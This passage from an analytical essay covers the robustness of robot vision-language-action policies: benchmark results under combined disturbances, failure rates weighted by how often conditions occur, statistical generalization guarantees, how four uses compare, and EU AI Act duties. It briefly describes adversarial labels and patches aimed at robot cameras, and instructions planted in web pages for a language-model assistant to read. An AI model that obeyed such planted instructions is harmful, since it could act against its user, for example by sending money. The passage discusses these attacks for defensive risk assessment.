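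Tramèr and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance. In image classifiers, they trace it to "overly robust features" in the training data, which predict the right answer and which small alterations can't change. A classifier that relies only on these features will pass any test of robustness to small alterations, but it will also miss small alterations that change the right answer. The arrangement of objects in a LIBERO scene may be such a feature. If each arrangement nearly always goes with one task, a policy can work out what to do without the instruction, and rewording the instruction won't affect its behaviour.

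Training for invariance can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. If developers write ten versions of every instruction and penalise the policy for acting differently between them, a policy that ignores instructions incurs no penalty. Developers can prevent this by including pairs of examples with the same scene but instructions for different tasks, so that a policy that ignores the words fails half of those runs. Similarly, a policy that has learned to ignore small dark patches in images needs examples in which the patch matters, such as coffee near the rim of a mug.

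More varied training data helped in LIBERO-Plus, though unevenly. After Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. Newer policies have narrowed the gap between standard and altered tasks without such data. *Vision-Language-Delta-Action* (2026) reports a policy that scores 98.5% on the standard tasks and 84.5% on LIBERO-Plus, where it beats π0.5 by 10.9 points.

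### Several changes at once

In a real kitchen, the camera may have moved on the same day that the light is poor. A developer who tests such changes separately and assumes they act independently may overestimate how well a policy handles both. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs per pair, and found that it consistently did worse than independence predicts. The policy keeps 61% of its normal success with a moved camera and 38% from a new starting pose, so independence predicts that with both it would keep about 24% and succeed in 23% of runs.

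Combining more disturbances does more damage. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted disturbances into three categories, which affect the image, the spatial layout or the execution of commands. Twelve VLAs kept an average of 16.5% of their undisturbed performance when the combined disturbances came from one category, 8.5% when they came from two and 2.9% when they came from all three. The number of disturbances also rose, from two to four to eight, so the extra categories alone don't explain the decline. Xiao and colleagues picked combinations that were especially harmful to two of the policies, so ordinary combinations should do less damage.

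Fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations recorded under the four-change combination raised its score under that combination by 31.8 points in scenes held out from training. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data, which alters one factor at a time, raised it by 10.9 points. This suggests that developers should train on the combinations they expect. The test used the same combination as the training, so it doesn't show whether such training helps with other combinations.

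Combinations of changes matter more when they are more common. If seven changes each independently affect 10% of runs, 48% of runs have no change, 37% have exactly one and 15% have two or more. Testing each change separately would then cover 85% of runs, but it would cover far fewer in a home where several things usually differ from the laboratory.

### From failure rates to a requirement

A developer who knows how often a policy fails under each condition still needs to know how often the condition occurs. Let $p_c$ be the share of runs in which condition $c$ holds, and $f_c$ the share of those runs that fail. Each combination of changes counts as a condition of its own, so that every run falls under exactly one. The overall failure rate is

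$$F = \sum_c p_c f_c .$$

Suppose π0.5 fails in 3% of normal runs, as in Chen and colleagues' undisturbed tests, and in 81% of runs when commands arrive 400 ms late, as in Siddique and colleagues' validation runs. If such delays affect 5 of every 100 runs, those 5 runs produce an average of 4.05 failures and the other 95 produce 2.85, for a total of 6.9. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies used different sets of LIBERO tasks and the 5% figure is not based on any measurement.

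The formula also gives how robust a policy must be for a particular use. If the owner will accept four failures in a hundred runs, normal conditions account for 2.85 of them, which leaves 1.15 for the five delayed runs, so the policy may fail in at most 23% of delayed runs. ReGround failed in 10%, which would meet this requirement. A better network connection that reduced delays to 1.2% of runs would also keep total failures within the owner's limit, without any change to the policy.

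Rare conditions cause a larger share of failures as a policy improves under normal conditions. If developers cut the failure rate under normal conditions from 3% to 0.5% but did nothing about delays, delays would cause about 90% of the remaining failures. Improving the standard LIBERO score further would then make almost no difference to the owner.

A benchmark's overall score is the same sum with weights its designers chose. LIBERO-MOR weights its 22 disturbances equally, and ten of them affect the image, so vision makes up 45% of the total and delay less than 5%. Chen and colleagues point out that a site with frequent communication delays may need a different profile from one with poor visibility. For π0.5, the reported shares correspond to 74% success in altered lighting and 33% under motion blur, so a buyer should check the scores for the disturbances at their own site.

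Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If $L_c$ is the average loss from a failure under condition $c$, the developer should compare the terms $p_c f_c L_c$. A delayed command that smashes a glass may matter more than twenty runs that leave a mug on the counter, so delays could deserve attention even if they affected only one run in a thousand.

Nearly all the failure rates above come from simulation and may not apply to a real robot. Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks under seven conditions on a physical arm with ACT. Simulated success explained only about half of the variation in real success ($R^2 = 0.49$). The share of normal success that the policy kept under each change was closer, differing by an average of 12 points between simulation and hardware. A developer might therefore measure normal success on the real robot and take only the relative loss from simulation. However,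 the evidence for this approach is weak because the study tested only one policy, with 20 trials per condition.

### Where the sum breaks down

The calculation assumes that $p_c$ stays the same whatever the policy does. This is reasonable for network delays, but an attacker chooses how often to attack, and will attack more often if the attack works.

An attack's past frequency can be far below its future frequency, because people can deliberately repeat one that works. Suppose a warehouse finds a hostile label in one run out of 10,000, and the label always makes the robot fail. By the formula, the label causes 0.01 failures per hundred runs, too few to justify the cost of a fix. But if a competitor or a bored employee learns that the label works, they can put one in every aisle by the next morning, and the failure rate then approaches 100%. Robots with the same weights have the same weakness,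 so they may also all fail at once.

For attacks, the developer should assess what an opponent could do instead of relying on frequency. That means finding out who can reach the camera, the software or the training data, what they would gain, and how bad the worst result would be. If an outsider can reach an input and the worst result is serious, the relevant failure rate is the highest one the outsider can cause. The previous section's noise tests show that an average over random alterations can't replace this worst-case rate.

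Preferences cause a different problem because people disagree about which runs have failed. If a robot always stacks mugs the way 70% of households want, its average failure rate is 30%, but it fails every time for the other 30% of households, and better grasping won't change that. A standard test will show no failures if the demonstrator stacked mugs the way the majority wants.

If $f_{c,u}$ is the failure rate as user $u$ would judge it, a developer must decide whether to report the rate for the average user or the worst-served one. How quickly the robot learns also matters. A household in the minority loses one run if one correction is enough, but will probably stop using a robot that needs correcting every time. The number of corrections a robot needs before it does what its owner wants is therefore a better measure of robustness to preferences than a success rate, although none of the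 benchmarks above reports it.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A developer who can't list all the conditions can sample them. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, turn a sample into a guarantee for new environments, where an environment might be a particular mug on a particular spot or a room with its furniture. Their method has three steps:

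1. Clone varied demonstrations with a policy that takes a random code $z$ as an extra input.
2. Run the policy in $N$ further environments, drawn at random, and shift the probabilities towards codes that do well.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the average cost in new environments.

The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, and for most tasks it is simply 1 for a failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

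$$C_{\text{new}} \;\le\; C_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

$C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the $N$ environments. KL measures how far the second step moved the probabilities of the codes. The guarantee is weaker when they move a long way, because the policy may have adapted to the sample instead of the task.

For picking up mugs, a slightly tighter version of the bound, with 500 simulated environments, guaranteed a success rate of 93.0% with 99% confidence. The policy succeeded in 98.4% of 500 new simulated environments, and on a physical arm it picked up the mug in 74 of 75 attempts. For pushing boxes, the guarantee was 88.8% on an easier version of the task and 79.1% on a harder one. On the harder version, the physical arm scored 80% in each of three sets of 15 pushes, just above the guarantee. On the easier version it scored 80%, 87%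 and 93%, so two of the three sets fell below the guarantee.

Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall. With 15 pushes in a set, chance could also explain it. Either way, the theorem doesn't apply to the physical arm, because new environments must come from the same distribution as the $N$ training environments, which were all simulated. The demonstrations can come from elsewhere, so people can record them wherever it is convenient.

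The guarantee is for an average, so a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 93% across homes could work perfectly in 93% of them and fail every time in the rest. It doesn't cover a gripper that wears out later, unless the sample included worn grippers in the right proportion. It also doesn't cover an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose environments at random.

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a very large sample of environments. Suppose a policy never failed in any of the $N$ environments and the second step changed nothing, so that KL is zero. The tighter version of the bound would still require about 10,000 environments to guarantee a failure rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence. That many may be feasible in a simulator, but a company would struggle to find 10,000 real kitchens.

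### Four uses compared

The same policy may be robust enough for one job and not for another. The table rates four uses by how much of each kind of robustness they need. The ratings are judgements based on who uses the system, what changes around it and who has access to it.

| Use | Preferences | Dynamics | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | Low | High, over a narrow range | Low at the camera, higher for software |
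| Home robot | High | Moderate, over a wide range | Low at the camera, high for shared software |
| Car | Moderate | High, including rare conditions | High |
| Language model assistant | High | Low for text, higher with tools | High if it can act on its own |

Engineers decide what a factory arm does, so it hardly needs to respond to preferences. A policy like ACT, which ignores instructions but has a higher success rate under normal conditions, could be the better choice. The arm repeats its task so often that even a small failure rate causes many stoppages. At 10,000 cycles a day, a 3% failure rate means 300 stoppages and a 0.1% rate means ten. The arm's conditions are few and measurable, so the failure-rate sum is more trustworthy here than anywhere else. Engineers can also remove a condition, such as by replacing worn pads on a schedule. A fence keeps strangers away from the camera, but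 they could still tamper with a software update or the labels on incoming boxes.

A home robot has to do what a particular household wants, in a kitchen its developers have never seen. It needs to follow instructions and corrections, and to tolerate new camera angles and starting positions, the changes that reduced performance most in LIBERO-Plus. When it is unsure, it can often put an object down and ask, so it needs less robustness than its failure rate alone would suggest. Few people have both access to someone's kitchen and a reason to attack the robot there with a printed patch. An attack on the software of a hundred thousand such robots is more worrying. A separate limit on the arm's speed and force would reduce the harm from any cause.

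For a car, rare conditions can outweigh common ones because a single failure does so much harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a car crashes on one in a million dry trips, while one trip in a thousand involves black ice and the car crashes on 1% of those. Ice then causes ten crashes per million trips and dry roads cause one, so more dry-road demonstrations would barely improve safety. A car also needs more robustness to adversarial inputs than a home robot does, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign and stopping in traffic is itself dangerous. Passengers' preferences about route and comfort matter, but traffic law limits how far the car should follow them.

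A language model assistant serves millions of people who want different things from the same words, so it needs to respond to preferences at least as much as a home robot does. Appending a word to a text always has the same effect, so the dynamics only become an issue when the assistant uses tools that may change, such as a calendar or a payment system. Attacks take little effort, because anyone can type one or plant instructions in a web page that the assistant will read. If one attempt in a thousand works, an attacker who makes a thousand different attempts has about a 63% chance of success. This matters far more for an assistant that can send money than for one that suggests recipes.

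### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, which can be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. They must also be resilient against people who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

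The Article therefore covers changed dynamics and adversarial inputs in outline, but does not address whether a system does what a particular user prefers. It sets no failure rate, so a developer has to argue that the system's failure rate is appropriate to its purpose. A table of conditions with their frequencies, failure rates and losses would be a sensible basis for that argument.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start dates. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Not all four uses come under Article 15. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval rules, and a general assistant comes under the Article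 only if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants.

### Should every policy be robust in the worst case?

A stricter rule would require every policy to work under the worst input within some limit, wherever it is used. The best argument for it is that nobody knows the frequencies. The 5% for delays was an assumption, and developers selling a product have an incentive to assume a low number. The stricter rule doesn't depend on such an estimate, and it still holds when an attacker appears.

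The case for robustness is stronger for large fleets. A hundred thousand robots doing 50 tasks a day complete five million runs, so an input with a one-in-a-million chance per run occurs about five times a day, even without an attacker. Policies are also used in places their developers didn't plan for. A policy developed for a factory arm may end up being used in a restaurant kitchen with no safety fence.

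One objection is that the rule replaces one guess with another. The rule has to limit how much an attacker can change, because an attacker with no limit could make a 50 sign identical to a real 80 sign, and no policy could pass. Somebody has to choose how many pixels may change or how large a patch may be, and that choice is no easier to justify than a frequency. A policy that passes within the limit can still fail on a slightly larger patch.

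Another objection is that even a modest loss of normal performance can outweigh the benefit. The retrained image encoder in the previous section raised OpenVLA's success rate under one attack from 0% to 34% and lowered its normal success rate by 1.5 points. If all failures are equally bad, the retraining does more good than harm only if attacks occur in more than about 4% of runs, the point at which the 34-point gain in attacked runs balances the 1.5-point loss in the others. If a failure under attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one run in 2,300.

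Applying the rule to preferences would be a mistake, because a robot that had to satisfy the most cautious possible user at every moment would handle everyone's glasses slowly, including those of the 70% who want speed. It would also have no reason to learn which kind of user it had.

The objections are convincing against requiring worst-case robustness for every policy and every action, but the calculation also shows that it is justified where outsiders can influence the input and a failure does far more harm than usual, as when a car reads road signs or an assistant can make payments. The protection needn't all come from the policy. A car can check a sign against a map, and a payment system can stop forged instructions by requiring the owner's confirmation, without making the assistant less responsive to real ones.
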